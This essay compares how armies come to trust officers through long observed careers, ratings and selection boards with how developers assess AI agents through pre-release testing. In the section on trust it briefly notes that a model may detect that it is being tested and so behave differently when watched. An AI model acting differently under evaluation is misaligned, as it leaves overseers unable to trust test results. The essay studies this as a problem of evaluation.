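# How armies come to trust officers, and whether testing can do the same for AI agents

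## What do armies rely on when they give an officer latitude, and what does an AI agent offer instead?

Latitude is the freedom to choose how to carry out a task without asking first. Armies grant it to officers by degrees, over a career in which superiors watch, rate and rank them before each larger command. Companies and governments now face a similar decision about how much an AI agent may do before a person has to approve. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can carry out multi-step tasks. It has no career to judge, so its developer offers results from tests run before release, and may replace the model with a new version soon afterwards. Whether such tests can substitute for an officer's record depends on what they measure and on how reliable the record itself is.

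### Mission command

The U.S. Army gives officers latitude under a doctrine called mission command, which its manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". A commander issues a mission order, which states the purpose of an operation and the result to attain, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The idea came from Prussia, where reformers concluded after Napoleon's victory at Jena that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote the principle into its regulations in 1888. The manual's American example is a letter of April 1864, in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him but set no plan of campaign, leaving him "free to execute it in your own way". Grant did ask to see Sherman's plan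 as early as possible. By then Sherman had fought under Grant at Shiloh and Vicksburg.

This latitude covers more than the choice of technique, because a subordinate has a duty to depart from the order once it no longer fits. If the enemy does something unforeseen and the commander is out of reach, the officer must act within the commander's intent (the short statement of purpose and desired end state that comes with the order) and report when possible. The officer has to notice that the plan has failed, work out what the commander would now want, and weigh the gain against the risk of disrupting everyone else's coordination. The commander is responsible for the result either way, since the doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility.

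This is why competence and mutual trust come first in the manual's list of principles. Commanders delegate according to a subordinate's capabilities and experience, and keep assessing both. The U.S. Army says there are "few shortcuts" to trust; it grows out of shared experience, and soldiers have to see values in action before they can rely on them. Much of that experience comes from training, where a commander can give mission orders when little is at stake, watch how subordinates solve the problem, and step in only to prevent something serious. Latitude also varies with the task. A river crossing by several units needs tight control, while a pursuit leaves much to subordinates' initiative.

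According to the manual, headquarters may regroup units so quickly in large-scale combat that commanders have to assume a basic level of competence in teams they have never met. They rely on shared schooling, doctrine and professional language, and so on the institution that trained those teams. Armies therefore do trust people they do not know personally, until events show that the trust was misplaced.

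Practice does not always match the doctrine. General Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea of mission command "confusing or insincere". His remark appears in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, published before the 2019 edition of the manual.

### From lieutenant to battalion commander

Almost every American officer starts in the lowest officer ranks. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*, updated in 2016, lists four main routes to a commission: the service academies, officer training at universities, officer candidate school and direct appointment. Those who enter at a higher rank are mostly doctors, lawyers, chaplains and others whose civilian skills the services want. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general, has argued that plenty of chief executives could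 serve as generals tomorrow. Critics answer that leading a fighting unit takes deep knowledge of military systems, tactics and decisions, which a civilian record does not show.

On commissioning day, superiors know a lieutenant's marks, fitness and conduct as a student, and how he or she did in exercises, but very little about how he or she leads soldiers. The first real evidence comes from leading a platoon. Under the U.S. Army's *Armor Branch* (2017), a career guide for tank and cavalry officers, a new lieutenant takes the branch's basic course and should then lead a platoon for at least 12 months. The guide is part of a pamphlet that has a later edition, the U.S. Army's *Officer Talent Management* (2023), so the exact periods may have changed. A tank platoon has four tanks and sixteen soldiers. The company commander sees its leader almost daily, at gunnery, in the field and in the motor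 pool, and can tell whether the lieutenant knows the job and whether the soldiers follow.

A captain commands a company of sixty to two hundred soldiers for about 18 months. Because a captain works through lieutenants, the battalion commander sees less of the officer and more of the company, including its readiness, its discipline and how its junior leaders develop. These results partly reflect the captain, but also the sergeants the captain inherited. Majors then mostly serve on staffs, as a battalion's operations officer or its executive officer (the second in command), where superiors can watch them plan and coordinate under pressure for a unit that somebody else commands. The next step is to command a battalion of several hundred soldiers as a lieutenant colonel. *Performance Requirements for Use in Officer Selection and Assignment*, a study by the research organisation HumRRO for the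 Army, follows the same sequence of posts and lists the duties of platoon leaders, company commanders, the two battalion staff posts and battalion commanders.

At each step superiors write an officer evaluation report, a periodic rating. For captains and above, the two rating officers also recommend the next three posts, as the U.S. Army guide requires, so each report contains a forecast. Promotion boards, panels of senior officers, then rank the candidates from their files. The Congressional Research Service gives the expectations that a House committee set out in 1980, when Congress passed the law that still frames the system:

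| Grade | Years of service at promotion | Expected promotion rate | Share of entrants projected to reach the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 4 | 95% | 87% |
| Major | 9–11 | 80% | 65% |
| Lieutenant colonel | 15–17 | 70% | 41% |
| Colonel | 21–23 | 50% | 18% |

The last column allows for death, disability and the limits on promotion but leaves out everyone who resigns, so the true shares may be lower. Lieutenants, captains and majors whom boards pass over twice normally have to leave the service, a rule known as "up or out". The U.S. Code sets a shorter minimum time in grade than the table suggests, barring boards from considering captains or majors with less than three years. Even so, an officer considered for battalion command has usually served some sixteen years and survived three competitive selections. The officer's record informs the board, and earlier selections based on such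 records have already removed many of the people the board would have worried about.

The board that selects a US Army officer for battalion command may know the candidate only on paper. Until the 1980s, brigade commanders and generals picked their own battalion commanders, a system that an early 2020 article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes as nepotistic. A central board now makes the choice, mainly by reading evaluation reports, though how well such reports and boards predict performance is disputed. The choice also affects who later leads the Army, since close to 90 per cent of generals had commanded a battalion. The Army added several days of tests and interviews from 2020 but dropped them in 2025, according to Army Times' *Army cancels Biden-era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias* (2025). Even without them, the board can draw on years of observation by people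 who knew the candidate, condensed in the evaluation reports.

### An agent on the day of release

An AI agent is built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Each set of trained weights is a model version. Further training produces a new version, which the developer may offer under the old name. The agent combines this model with tools (such as a web browser or access to a company's files), some form of memory, and instructions. Changing the tools, memory or instructions can alter what the agent does even when the weights stay the same. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) envision agents that refine options for a brigade's staff.

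A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as several hundred software faults that a model has to repair, with automatic checks of each repair. Developers run benchmarks to compare models. Benchmarks are one part of pre-deployment evaluation, which covers all testing before release. It also includes review by outside bodies and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour.

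By release day, a developer typically has benchmark scores, findings from adversarial testers, results from simulated jobs in closed computer environments, and some experience from its own staff's use of the model. In some respects this is more evidence than any army has about a lieutenant. A tester can put one version of the model through the same situation a thousand times, change a single detail, run it again and read the log of every action. Nobody can do that with a person, because a person remembers the last exercise.

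The developer has no equivalent of an officer's time leading a platoon. It has not seen the new version work for months inside customers' own systems, with their odd data and half-written instructions, and among people who stand to gain by deceiving the model. It may have a long record of earlier versions, but how well that record applies to the new one is uncertain. The nearest military comparison is a newly commissioned lieutenant who has excellent marks but has not yet led a platoon. The Army gives that lieutenant sixteen people and a company commander close by, whereas a developer may release a model to a very large number of users at once.

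### Three questions inside the word "trust"

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), written for the British defence institute RUSI, explains that traditional definitions of trust assume a reasonable belief in both the competence and the goodwill of the trusted party. Most also require some risk of betrayal. Some writers conclude that the word does not apply to machines, which have no good or bad intentions. The paper, which discusses the narrower AI systems of its time, avoids this objection by counting positive expectations about a system's behaviour as trust, whatever lies behind the behaviour. That definition is adequate for most purposes, but it leaves out goodwill, which gave commanders grounds for expectations about how an officer would act in situations nobody had yet observed. Anyone who applies it to an AI agent has to find those grounds elsewhere.

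With motives set aside, three questions remain, and good evidence on one may be worth little on another.

Tests are best suited to showing whether an agent can do the task. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the U.S. Army War College, observes that people now understand trust in military AI largely as reliability, meaning that somebody has validated that the system gives accurate, robust and repeatable results under its expected conditions of use. Pfaff thinks this standard is fine for software that recognises enemy vehicles, because an operator can in principle check an identification and have the model retrained if it was wrong. But Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Mission command guards against the same lapse with people, since a commander who delegates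 still has to check on subordinates.

Pfaff finds validated reliability a weak guide to whether an AI agent will judge well and behave when nobody is looking. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation, so a single outcome reveals little about judgment. Anyone who rates a captain after a lost exercise faces the same difficulty, and armies cope, to the extent that they do, by collecting many cases seen by several superiors. Pfaff proposes assessing people and machines together over repeated decision cycles and watching for drift, which comes close to asking for a track record. An officer's soldiers and peers see much of the conduct that superiors miss, but an agent's tester has to construct a situation that seems unobserved, and the model may detect that it is a test.

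Promotion boards hardly need to ask whether an officer will be the same next month. Officers do change, through illness, drink or promotion itself, but usually slowly enough for colleagues to notice. A developer can replace an AI agent's model overnight, and the agent's earlier record then belongs, strictly speaking, to a different system.

### How much a prediction is worth

An army that gives an officer latitude is forecasting the officer's performance from past evidence. Psychologists' standard measure of how good such forecasts are is predictive validity, the correlation between a score and later performance. It runs from 0, where the score carries no information about performance, to 1, where it predicts performance perfectly.

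Suppose an army tests 200 officers and later measures how well each of them commands, and that the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a correlation of 0.3. Of the 100 officers in the top half on the test, about 60 will also be in the top half on performance, compared with about 50 if the test did not predict performance at all. The share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians, which gives 0.597 for a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0.37 raises the number to about 62, and one of 0.5 to about 67.

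So if a test has a validity of 0.3, about 40 of every 100 people who score in the top half will still perform in the bottom half. That makes the test weak evidence for a decision about one officer. But an army that makes thousands of appointments may find it worthwhile to get ten more good officers per hundred than it would by choosing at random, and the gain grows if it can be more selective. Of those who score in the top tenth on the same test, roughly 70 in 100 perform in the top half.

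Calculating a test's validity also requires both the scores and a measure of how the same people later performed. Armies have such a measure, even if it is often only another superior's rating. For AI agents, the calculation would require test scores and a measured record in ordinary use for each of a fair number of models, and a developer may withdraw a model before anyone has compiled its record.

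## How well do evaluation reports and promotion boards predict an officer's later performance?

Armies have written ratings of every officer they consider for battalion command, but researchers have mostly been able to compare them only with later ratings or promotions. The firmest figure is for cadets, whose scores in officer training correlate at about 0.3 with supervisors' opinions of them some four years later. It is harder to establish whether evaluation reports predict how an officer will lead in war, and the closest evidence comes from the Royal Navy in the age of sail.

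### Two raters and a limit on top marks

Two superiors normally write a US Army officer's evaluation report. The rater, usually the immediate boss, judges how the officer performed during the period. The senior rater, who is higher in the chain of command, judges the officer's potential for larger jobs. On the forms the National Guard described in 2013, the rater ticks one of four boxes, from "excels" down to "unsatisfactory", and the senior rater ticks one of four from "most qualified" down to "not qualified". Both add a written account. In training slides, the US Army urges senior raters to make theirs quantifiable, for example by stating where the officer ranks among others of the same grade.

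The Army's software keeps a running count, called a profile, of the ratings each rater and senior rater gives. It limits the top rating to fewer than half of the officers of a given grade whom that person has rated, so a senior rater who has reported on twenty captains can have rated at most nine of them "most qualified". Before the 2013 forms, only senior raters had a profile. The current instructions, in the U.S. Army's *DA PAM 623–3* (2025), still include profiles for both raters and senior raters.

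The limit exists because ratings drift upwards, and a board learns nothing from a top mark that almost everyone has. A personnel official quoted in Army News Service's *Army to change Officer Evaluation Reports* (2012) said that inflation had prompted every earlier redesign of the report, and that the Army wanted the new version to make raters accountable and identify the best officers more accurately.

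A top box shows where an officer stood among the people one superior rated, and those groups differ in quality. Because top boxes are limited, the fifth-best captain in a strong brigade may not get one, even if that captain is better than the best in a weak brigade. Superiors also rank officers in different ways. Major General J.P. McGee, who led the Army's task force on talent management, told Army Times that as a brigade commander he "surely" ranked his company commanders differently from the way his fellow brigade commanders ranked theirs.

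The U.S. Army's evaluation regulation, *AR 623–3* (2025), requires a further review when a report records an officer's removal from a post for cause. It also has rules for cases in which one supervisor acts as both rater and senior rater, an arrangement that largely removes the safeguard of a second opinion.

### About a minute for each file

Army Times reported in 2019 that a board of 25 senior leaders reviewed nearly 1,000 files a year to select officers for battalion command. Each member spent just over a minute on a file before scoring it, and the combined scores ranked the officers on an order of merit list. *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army* (McConville and McGee, 2019) puts the average at two minutes and contrasts it with the weeks the Army spends choosing a private for the Ranger Regiment. McConville was then the Army's chief of staff.

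Even at one minute a file, each board member reads for about seventeen hours. If an officer receives about one report a year, the file holds around fifteen, which leaves roughly four seconds for each. Readers presumably look at the boxes, a few sentences by the senior raters and the sequence of posts. According to the U.S. Army slides, nobody can predict a board's decision from a single top box, because boards judge the series of reports, an approach the Army calls the "Whole File Concept".

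Having 25 readers reduces the effect of any one reader's haste or mood, but it doesn't correct a rater's mistake, because all 25 read the same file.

The Modern War Institute's article dates the end of personal choice to the 1980s, but McConville and McGee date it to 1975, as part of the Army's reforms after Vietnam. They fault the old system because it lacked oversight and could lead to uneven treatment of officers across the Army. The senior officers who made those choices had one advantage over a board, since they could choose people they had watched at work.

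### What cadets' scores predicted

The Army's own researchers ran the clearest test of whether early judgements of officers predict their later performance. In *Cadet Training and Personality Metrics Longitudinally Predict Officer In-unit Performance*, Legree, Purl and colleagues (2019) collected supervisors' ratings of 1,068 lieutenants and captains and matched them with data from the officers' time as cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), the Army's programme at universities. The officers had served an average of 4.3 years since commissioning when their supervisors rated them.

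One set of predictors came from the order of merit score, which the Army uses to choose cadets for active-duty posts and critical jobs. It combines about twenty pieces of information, including university grades, fitness tests and instructors' ratings of leadership. The other set came from a questionnaire that cadets completed at a nine-week summer camp, with scales for traits such as stress tolerance, hostility to authority and readiness to take charge of a group.

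The researchers measured performance by averaging supervisors' confidential ratings of each officer on eight aspects of the job, including technical and tactical duties, writing, self-control and organisational ability. Supervisors rated each aspect on a seven-point scale from "well below average" to "truly exceptional". These ratings were for research, separate from the official evaluation report.

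| Information from cadet days | Officers with data | Correlation with supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Order of merit score | 767 | 0.31 |
| Its leadership part | 772 | 0.25 |
| Its fitness part | 746 | 0.09 |
| Its academic part | 772 | 0.05 |
| Score and its parts, reweighted | about 740 | 0.33 |
| Personality questionnaire | 578 | 0.28 |
| All of these together | 533 | 0.37 |

The last three rows give R, the correlation between the ratings and the best-fitting weighted combination of several predictors. Incomplete data reduced the samples, so the main result of 0.37 is based on about half of the 1,068 officers.

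That figure is also slightly too high, because a formula that weights 21 predictors to suit 533 people will fit some of the chance patterns in their data. Even 21 columns of random numbers would be expected to give an R of around 0.2. Legree and colleagues report a standard adjustment for this, which lowers the 0.37 to about 0.32. The same adjustment lowers the questionnaire's 0.28 to about 0.22 but barely changes the 0.33 for training scores, which used only four predictors. Among the 533 officers with complete data, the adjusted figure for training scores alone is about 0.27, so the questionnaire added a little.

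Other people's observations of cadets were the best predictor of their later ratings. Army ROTC's *FY16 OML Model* (2013), the formula for cadets due to be commissioned in 2016, gave 50 per cent of its points for academic results and 35 per cent for leadership. Most of the leadership points came from observations by the professor of military science, the officer who runs a university's programme. Yet in the 2019 study the leadership part predicted ratings far better than the academic part. The Army changed its formula several times over the years the study covers, so the 2016 weights do not apply to everyone in it.

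*Investigating Army Officer Classification* (Ford, Russell and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, gave the same ranking. The researchers had good data on 2,717 officers, whose performance they measured two to eight years after collecting the cadet data. The cadet leadership score was the most consistent predictor across branches and for both lieutenants and captains. The researchers then simulated assigning officers to branches using such data. In the simulation, performance improved substantially in military intelligence and three other branches, but hardly at all in infantry, armour and aviation. They thought the Army might need a wider range of measures for those last three.

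Both studies therefore suggest that instructors who watch a cadet lead over months notice something that a different superior, in a real unit, still notices years later. Neither study tested whether evaluation reports predict later performance.

### When the yardstick is another rating

A supervisor's rating measures performance only to the extent that the supervisor sees the performance and marks it fairly. In the study by Legree and colleagues, supervisors rated officers on eight aspects of the job, but a single underlying factor accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the marks. Officers who write well may also tend to be fit, disciplined and inventive, or supervisors may form a general impression of an officer and mark every aspect to match it. The data are consistent with either explanation.

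If supervisors' ratings contain random error, the true link between cadet scores and later performance is stronger than 0.33. But if instructors and supervisors share a preference, such as for confident speakers, the correlation will overstate how well cadet scores predict leadership. Keeping the ratings confidential removed one source of distortion, because supervisors could not use them to protect or advance anyone's career, but the ratings still reflected only the views of superiors.

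Assignments may also account for part of the correlation. The Army gives cadets with high scores priority for critical positions. If those positions also make it easier to earn a good rating, a high score helps produce the rating it predicts.

Research on West Point, the Army's academy, measures officers' later performance by their careers instead of supervisors' ratings. Spain, Lin and Young (2020), in *Early predictors of successful military careers among West Point cadets*, followed 5,505 graduates from 13 classes who stayed long enough for the Army to consider them for early promotion to major. Their military grade average, which includes marks for the jobs they had held as cadets, predicted early promotion and selection for battalion command considerably better than cognitive ability or academic grades did, and this advantage lasted over 16 years. In RAND's *United States Service Academy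 Admissions*, applicants with higher admission scores were more likely to graduate and to become lieutenant colonels.

These studies follow large numbers of officers over long periods, but they measure success by promotion and selection for command, which boards decide mainly from evaluation reports. A cadet who pleases academy officers and later pleases raters will do well by this measure, whether or not the soldiers under that officer's command are well led. The studies show that the Army's judgements of a person are consistent over time, which is necessary for those judgements to be right but does not guarantee that they are.

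Civilian careers partly avoid this problem because promotion boards have no say in them. Huntington-Klein and Rose (2017) used West Point yearbooks from 1980 to 1984, in which classmates described each cadet. Alumni from other years judged each cadet's traits from these descriptions, and the researchers combined their judgments with distinctions awarded by the faculty. Cadets who came across as leaders, as determined or as sociable did better 31 to 35 years after graduation, in both military and civilian careers. However, a successful career in business is very different from leading a battalion under fire.

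None of these studies compares officers' evaluation reports with their later performance in combat. Such a comparison would need data from a war, a measure of each unit's results that allowed for its mission, enemy and equipment, and enough commanders to separate skill from luck.

### The officers nobody can follow up

Low correlations may also understate how good a selection system is. Researchers can measure later performance only for the people the Army kept and appointed, who resemble each other more than the original candidates did, a problem called range restriction. Their scores differ little, while everything else that affects performance (health, luck, the quality of the unit) varies as much as ever, so the score seems to matter less.

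If score and performance follow a joint normal distribution, we can calculate how much selection lowers the correlation between them. Let r be the correlation among all candidates, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among those selected divided by that among all candidates. The correlation among those selected is then ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). If r is 0.5 and the Army appoints the top half by score, u is about 0.60 and a researcher who studies only the appointed officers finds a correlation of about 0.33. If the Army appoints the top tenth, u falls to about 0.41 and the correlation to 0.23.

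Legree and colleagues argue that their results are probably lower bounds, because some people are missing from the data and because their officers worked in many different occupations. They offer no corrected figure. The point about missing people is sound, since cadets who dropped out of training never received a supervisor's rating. But correcting for them would not fix any flaws in the ratings as a measure of performance.

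Range restriction is more severe for evaluation reports than for cadet scores, because boards have already used the reports to select officers several times before they compete for battalion command. Among the officers who win a command, the remaining differences between files might predict almost nothing, even if the reports had been very useful for removing weak officers earlier. Giving battalions to a random sample of rejected candidates would be a clean test, but no army is likely to try it.

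Boards also name alternates, who take over when a place falls vacant, as one did before the Army's 2019 trial of a new assessment. Researchers could make a small natural comparison between alternates and the officers the board ranked above them, but both groups would have strong files, and researchers would learn little about the officers whom boards rejected outright.

### What the Royal Navy's patronage adds

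In the age of sail, the British Navy recorded whether a captain captured or sank an enemy ship, lost his own or broke off, which gives a measure of performance that modern armies lack. Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, assembled records of 5,848 naval officers and 3,904 ships between 1690 and 1849 to test whether officers with family connections to the Navy's leaders performed worse than the rest.

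The decisive step in a naval career was promotion to post-captain, the rank that brought command of larger warships, after which officers rose by seniority. Voth and Xu used family trees to identify officers related to the First Lord of the Admiralty or the Admiral of the Fleet. They counted people as related if they were up to sixteen steps apart, a loose definition that still picked out relatively close relations by the standards of the British elite. Politics in London kept changing who held the two posts, so the same officer could be connected one year and unconnected the next.

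The researchers compared officers in the five-year window around their promotion. Connected and unconnected officers performed about equally before promotion. Afterwards, officers who were connected when promoted had about 0.13 more captures, sinkings or battle actions a year, compared with an average of 0.18 for all officers in the comparison. The gap remained when the relative had left office, and when the researchers allowed for the guns, age and crew of the ships. Connected captains also won more duels between single ships, mainly because fewer of their fights were inconclusive.

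Voth and Xu explain this with a model in which an admiral must judge an officer's ability from past performance, which depends partly on luck. Let σ² be the variance of ability among officers and τ² the variance that luck adds to their results. A sensible admiral estimates ability as a weighted average of the officer's own results and the group average, with a weight of σ² / (σ² + τ²) on the officer's results. If luck and ability vary equally, the weight is one half, and the estimate falls halfway between the officer's results and the group average. An admiral who knows the officer's family and history can better tell luck from skill, and so can act on a good result with more confidence. The model also allows for favouritism, and beyond a certain level of it, the connected officers whom an admiral promotes are worse than the others.

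The data match both parts of the model. Admirals rewarded connected officers more for success in battle and punished them more for losing a ship, which simple nepotism does not easily explain. But connected captains did worse under administrations that favoured kin regardless of merit, and favouritism lessened during major wars. Voth and Xu later found in *Legacy on Deck* that sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than others did. They suggest selection as one reason.

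The study does not make a case for abolishing promotion boards, because it compares connected and unconnected officers within one system and cannot show how either group would have fared under a central board. Lieutenants had already passed an examination, and their battle record counted heavily towards promotion. Favouritism is harder to detect where there is no measure of performance like the number of ships captured. *Still Soldiers and Scholars* (Coumbe, Condly and Skimmyhorn) describes how connections, political influence and chance governed commissions in many of the US Army's technical branches during the First World War.

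The finding does show a drawback of impartiality. A board that doesn't know the candidate personally is less likely to be swayed by private interests, but it has to rely on the reports to learn what people who know the candidate could have told it. The noisier the reports are, the less a board can justify treating an exceptional file as proof of an exceptional officer.

### Many raters over many years

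Defenders of the system can reply that no single report has to be very accurate, because an officer considered for battalion command has worked for several raters in different places. One may have been too strict, and another may have had an unusually strong group of captains to rank, but these distortions tend to cancel out across postings.

If a single report correlates at 0.5 with an officer's true quality, and its errors are independent of the errors in other reports, the average of ten such reports would correlate at 0.88. That would be a far better predictor than any found in the studies of cadets, and it is the strongest reason to trust a long record more than any single report.

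Additional reports help less if raters make the same mistake. Suppose a single report's correlation is still 0.5, but a third of the error variance comes from a bias all raters share, such as favoring officers who brief well. Ten reports together then reach a correlation of only 0.67, and no number of reports can raise it above 0.71.

Superiors also tend to miss the same faults, because an officer behaves differently towards them than towards subordinates. A captain who bullies lieutenants but delivers results may get good reports from ten honest raters. In 2019 the Army tried out several days of tests and interviews, mostly on officers whom a board had already placed on the alternate list for battalion command. McConville and McGee write that some of those who failed showed signs of toxic behaviour, but they call their numbers anecdotal, and the trial was too small to show how common such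 cases are. The Army chose the peers and subordinates who would comment on each candidate in the trial. Army Times reported that candidates could previously pick them.

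## Can a few days of testing replace years of observation?

An officer's record takes years to build. Armies that needed officers quickly, or doubted their personnel records, have tried to learn as much in a few days through an assessment centre, where several observers score candidates on a series of exercises, tests and interviews. The British Army set one up for wartime officer candidates in 1942, and the US Army ran one for future battalion commanders from 2019 to 2025. Scores from such centres only weakly predict later performance. Where researchers could compare them with the same officers' grades from a two-year course, the grades predicted performance better.

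### From a twenty-minute interview to three days of tests

Until 1942 a British soldier who wanted a commission needed his commanding officer's recommendation and then a twenty-minute interview with a board. *The validation of the selection of male British army officers* (Dobson, 1991), a study for the Ministry of Defence, describes how this system broke down. By early 1941 the units that trained officer cadets were failing 20 to 40 per cent of them. Psychiatrists who examined officers after breakdowns concluded that many should never have held a commission. Stories circulated that boards had turned men down for a grammar-school education or socialist opinions, and by mid-1941 members of Parliament were asking up to thirty questions a week. B. S. Morris, a psychologist on the staff of the boards that replaced the old ones, thought the interview had depended on a social background that interviewer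 and candidate shared, but the war brought in candidates whom the interviewers did not know how to judge.

The new method came partly from Germany, where military psychologists had been testing officer candidates over several days since the 1920s. Sir Andrew Thorne, the general in charge of Scottish Command, had seen their work as military attaché in Berlin and encouraged the psychiatrists under him to experiment. According to *From the Science of Selection to Psychologising Civvy Street* (White, 2016), most of the psychiatrists who went to work for the Army came from the Tavistock Clinic, where psychoanalysts had treated patients one at a time. The first experimental board opened in Edinburgh at the end of 1941. A year later, seventeen War Office Selection Boards had replaced all the interview boards.

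Practice varied between boards until 1945. Dobson summarises a 1946 account of the best version of the procedure. Candidates spent the first day on written tests, including three twenty-minute intelligence tests, word associations, and two self-descriptions, one as a good friend would write it and the other as a severe critic would. On the second morning the staff divided them into squads of eight and set each squad a task without naming a leader. Command tasks, short talks, planning problems, obstacles and interviews filled the next day and a half. After a final group race on the fourth morning, the board met to decide. A colonel presided and made the final decision. Four officers with combat experience ran the practical tasks and ate with the candidates, a psychologist ran the tests, and a psychiatrist interviewed some of the men.

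The psychologists refused to draw up a list of officer qualities, because successful officers did not all show the same ones. They wanted to see how a man behaved in the role he would have to fill, and whether he could hold his own in a small group, give it direction and keep it from falling apart. Using a squad with no appointed leader, they could observe this in all eight men at once.

### The comparison of 1942

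The first evidence for the new method was poor. Two psychiatrists assessed two groups of fifty officers at a school for company commanders, using an intelligence test, a short questionnaire and an interview of about an hour. They agreed with the school's staff, who had watched the officers for five weeks, in 85 per cent of cases. Chance could have produced nearly as much agreement. A researcher named Reeve, whose later criticisms Dobson reports, estimated that the school failed only about one officer in ten. A psychiatrist who failed one in ten at random would have agreed with the school 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The psychiatrists and the staff could also read reports on how the officers had already performed, so their opinions may not have been independent.

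A larger test followed in 1942. Researchers traced about 1,200 cadets at ten training units, some of whom had come through the old interview boards and some through the new ones, and discussed their performance with the instructors. Dobson takes the results from Vernon and Parry (1949), in *Personnel Selection in the British Forces*:

| Chosen by | Cadets | Above average | Average | Below average or failed |
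|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interview boards | 491 | 22.1% | 41.3% | 36.6% |
| New selection boards | 721 | 34.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |

With samples of this size, a gap of 12 percentage points in the share above average is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Cadets from seven of the eight new boards did better than cadets from the old boards, and the advantage held across the ten units.

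The comparison has two serious flaws. Reeve learned from later conversations that the research staff had known which kind of board each cadet had attended. The researchers and instructors decided the results together in a conference, so a researcher who believed in the new boards could have unintentionally influenced the results. The new boards also gave every candidate an intelligence rating, and Reeve pointed out that this rating alone could have produced the difference. Morris's figures make that plausible. In investigations before 1945, the boards' final grade correlated with training grades at about 0.3, and the intelligence rating at 0.35. An hour of paper tests may therefore have done as much as the whole programme. Nevertheless, in 1948 a speaker in the House of Lords cited the comparison to defend similar boards for the civil service.

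The drop in training failures in the Middle East, often cited in the boards' favour, does not show that they worked either. Failures reportedly fell from between 20 and 40 in every hundred cadets to one, but at about that time the War Office had capped how many cadets the training units could reject.

### What the boards' grades predicted

Reeve carried out more than seventy studies between 1947 and 1951 and found that the boards' grades mostly correlated at 0.2 to 0.3 with grades in training. A correlation of 0.25 means that about 58 of every 100 people in the top half on the board's grade would also be in the top half in training. In one 1947 study, the correlation was 0.22 for the 2,685 cadets who finished. It was 0.28 for cadets who finished in the first quarter of 1950 and 0.15 for those who finished in the second. Vernon and Parry gave higher figures, between 0.4 and 0.5, but added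 that the result depended heavily on the skill of the board's members.

In one study, a board assessed 152 candidates. One psychiatrist interviewed half of them and a second interviewed the rest. The board's grades correlated with training results at 0.41 when the first psychiatrist sat on it and at −0.12 when the second did. Somebody later presented the study as evidence for psychiatric opinion but left out the second psychiatrist.

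The boards also disagreed with one another. Early on, researchers sent two matched groups of candidates to two boards. One board passed 23 per cent and the other 48 per cent. In a later trial, 116 men went before two boards a fortnight apart, and one board rejected or deferred more than a fifth of the men the other had passed. Agreement improved once the staff had the same training and forms. In 1945 two experienced teams observed the same 125 or so candidates without conferring, and their overall judgements correlated at 0.80. This is a respectable figure, but it measures only how closely the teams agreed.

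Few researchers followed the officers beyond training. Just before the British crossed the Rhine in 1945, a study of 500 infantry and artillery officers compared their board grades with their commanding officers' opinions of them. The correlation was 0.165 overall, 0.23 for officers under 23 and 0.06 for those 28 or over, perhaps because three days of tasks added little to the habits and reputations older men had already formed.

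Vernon and Parry also gave a corrected correlation of 0.35, double the original figure. If the correction allows only for range restriction, the formula in the previous section implies that grades varied less than half as much among the officers in the study as among all candidates. That is roughly the effect of keeping only the top sixth, but early boards passed between a quarter and a half of those they saw. So either the correction also allows for errors in the commanding officers' opinions, or it is too large. The true correlation probably lies between the original and corrected figures.

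Breakdowns under strain were one reason for creating the boards, but the boards' results in predicting them were discouraging. Researchers checked the board records of 89 officers who had suffered psychiatric breakdowns. Neither the final grade nor the president's opinion distinguished them from other officers. The psychiatrists had written more adverse reports on them than on other candidates, but had still recommended accepting 71 per cent of them. Dobson concludes that the boards predicted training performance moderately well, but that there is virtually no empirical evidence that they predicted job performance or did so better than the old interviews.

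### Churchill's objection and the Sandhurst grades

In December 1942 Winston Churchill complained to the Secretary of State for War that the new boards were sending many disappointed men back to the ranks, and argued that "the Commanding officer of a battalion or tank unit is the best judge". This is the simplest argument for observation over testing, and it has some force, since a commanding officer had watched the candidate for months. But commanding officers' recommendations had also been half of the previous system, which had just failed.

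In 1943 the Army opened a second body, the Regular Commissions Board, to choose permanent officers from men who already held wartime commissions. These men had led soldiers, often for years, which was a more realistic test than any board could stage. The Army tested them anyway because commanders in different theatres judged by different standards. A few days of common exercises gave the selectors a way to compare the records. Senior regular officers staffed this board without psychologists or psychiatrists. By 1946 the War Office boards no longer had psychiatrists either, and in the early 1960s the Regular Commissions Board took over those boards' remaining work.

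Its grades are the ones that researchers followed longest. A researcher named Clarke took two groups of regular officers and compared their board grades, and their later grades from the military academy at Sandhurst, with their annual confidential reports, the British counterpart of the evaluation report. The Sandhurst course then lasted about two years. Dobson gives these correlations with the confidential reports:

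| Earlier grade | Reports at five years (186 officers) | Reports at ten years (269 officers) |
|---|---|---|
| Board: final grade | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Board: intelligence rating | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sandhurst: officer qualities | 0.38 | not given |
| Sandhurst: character | not given | 0.53 |
| Sandhurst: academic or education grade | 0.22 | 0.31 |

In both groups, instructors' judgments of a cadet's conduct over two years agreed with later reports much more closely than the board's verdict did. They also agreed more closely than the instructors' own academic marks did, which matches the American results for cadets.

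The two columns describe different people, so the rise from 0.11 to 0.30 does not show that the board's judgement was borne out over time. The groups are also fairly small. With 186 officers, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.25.

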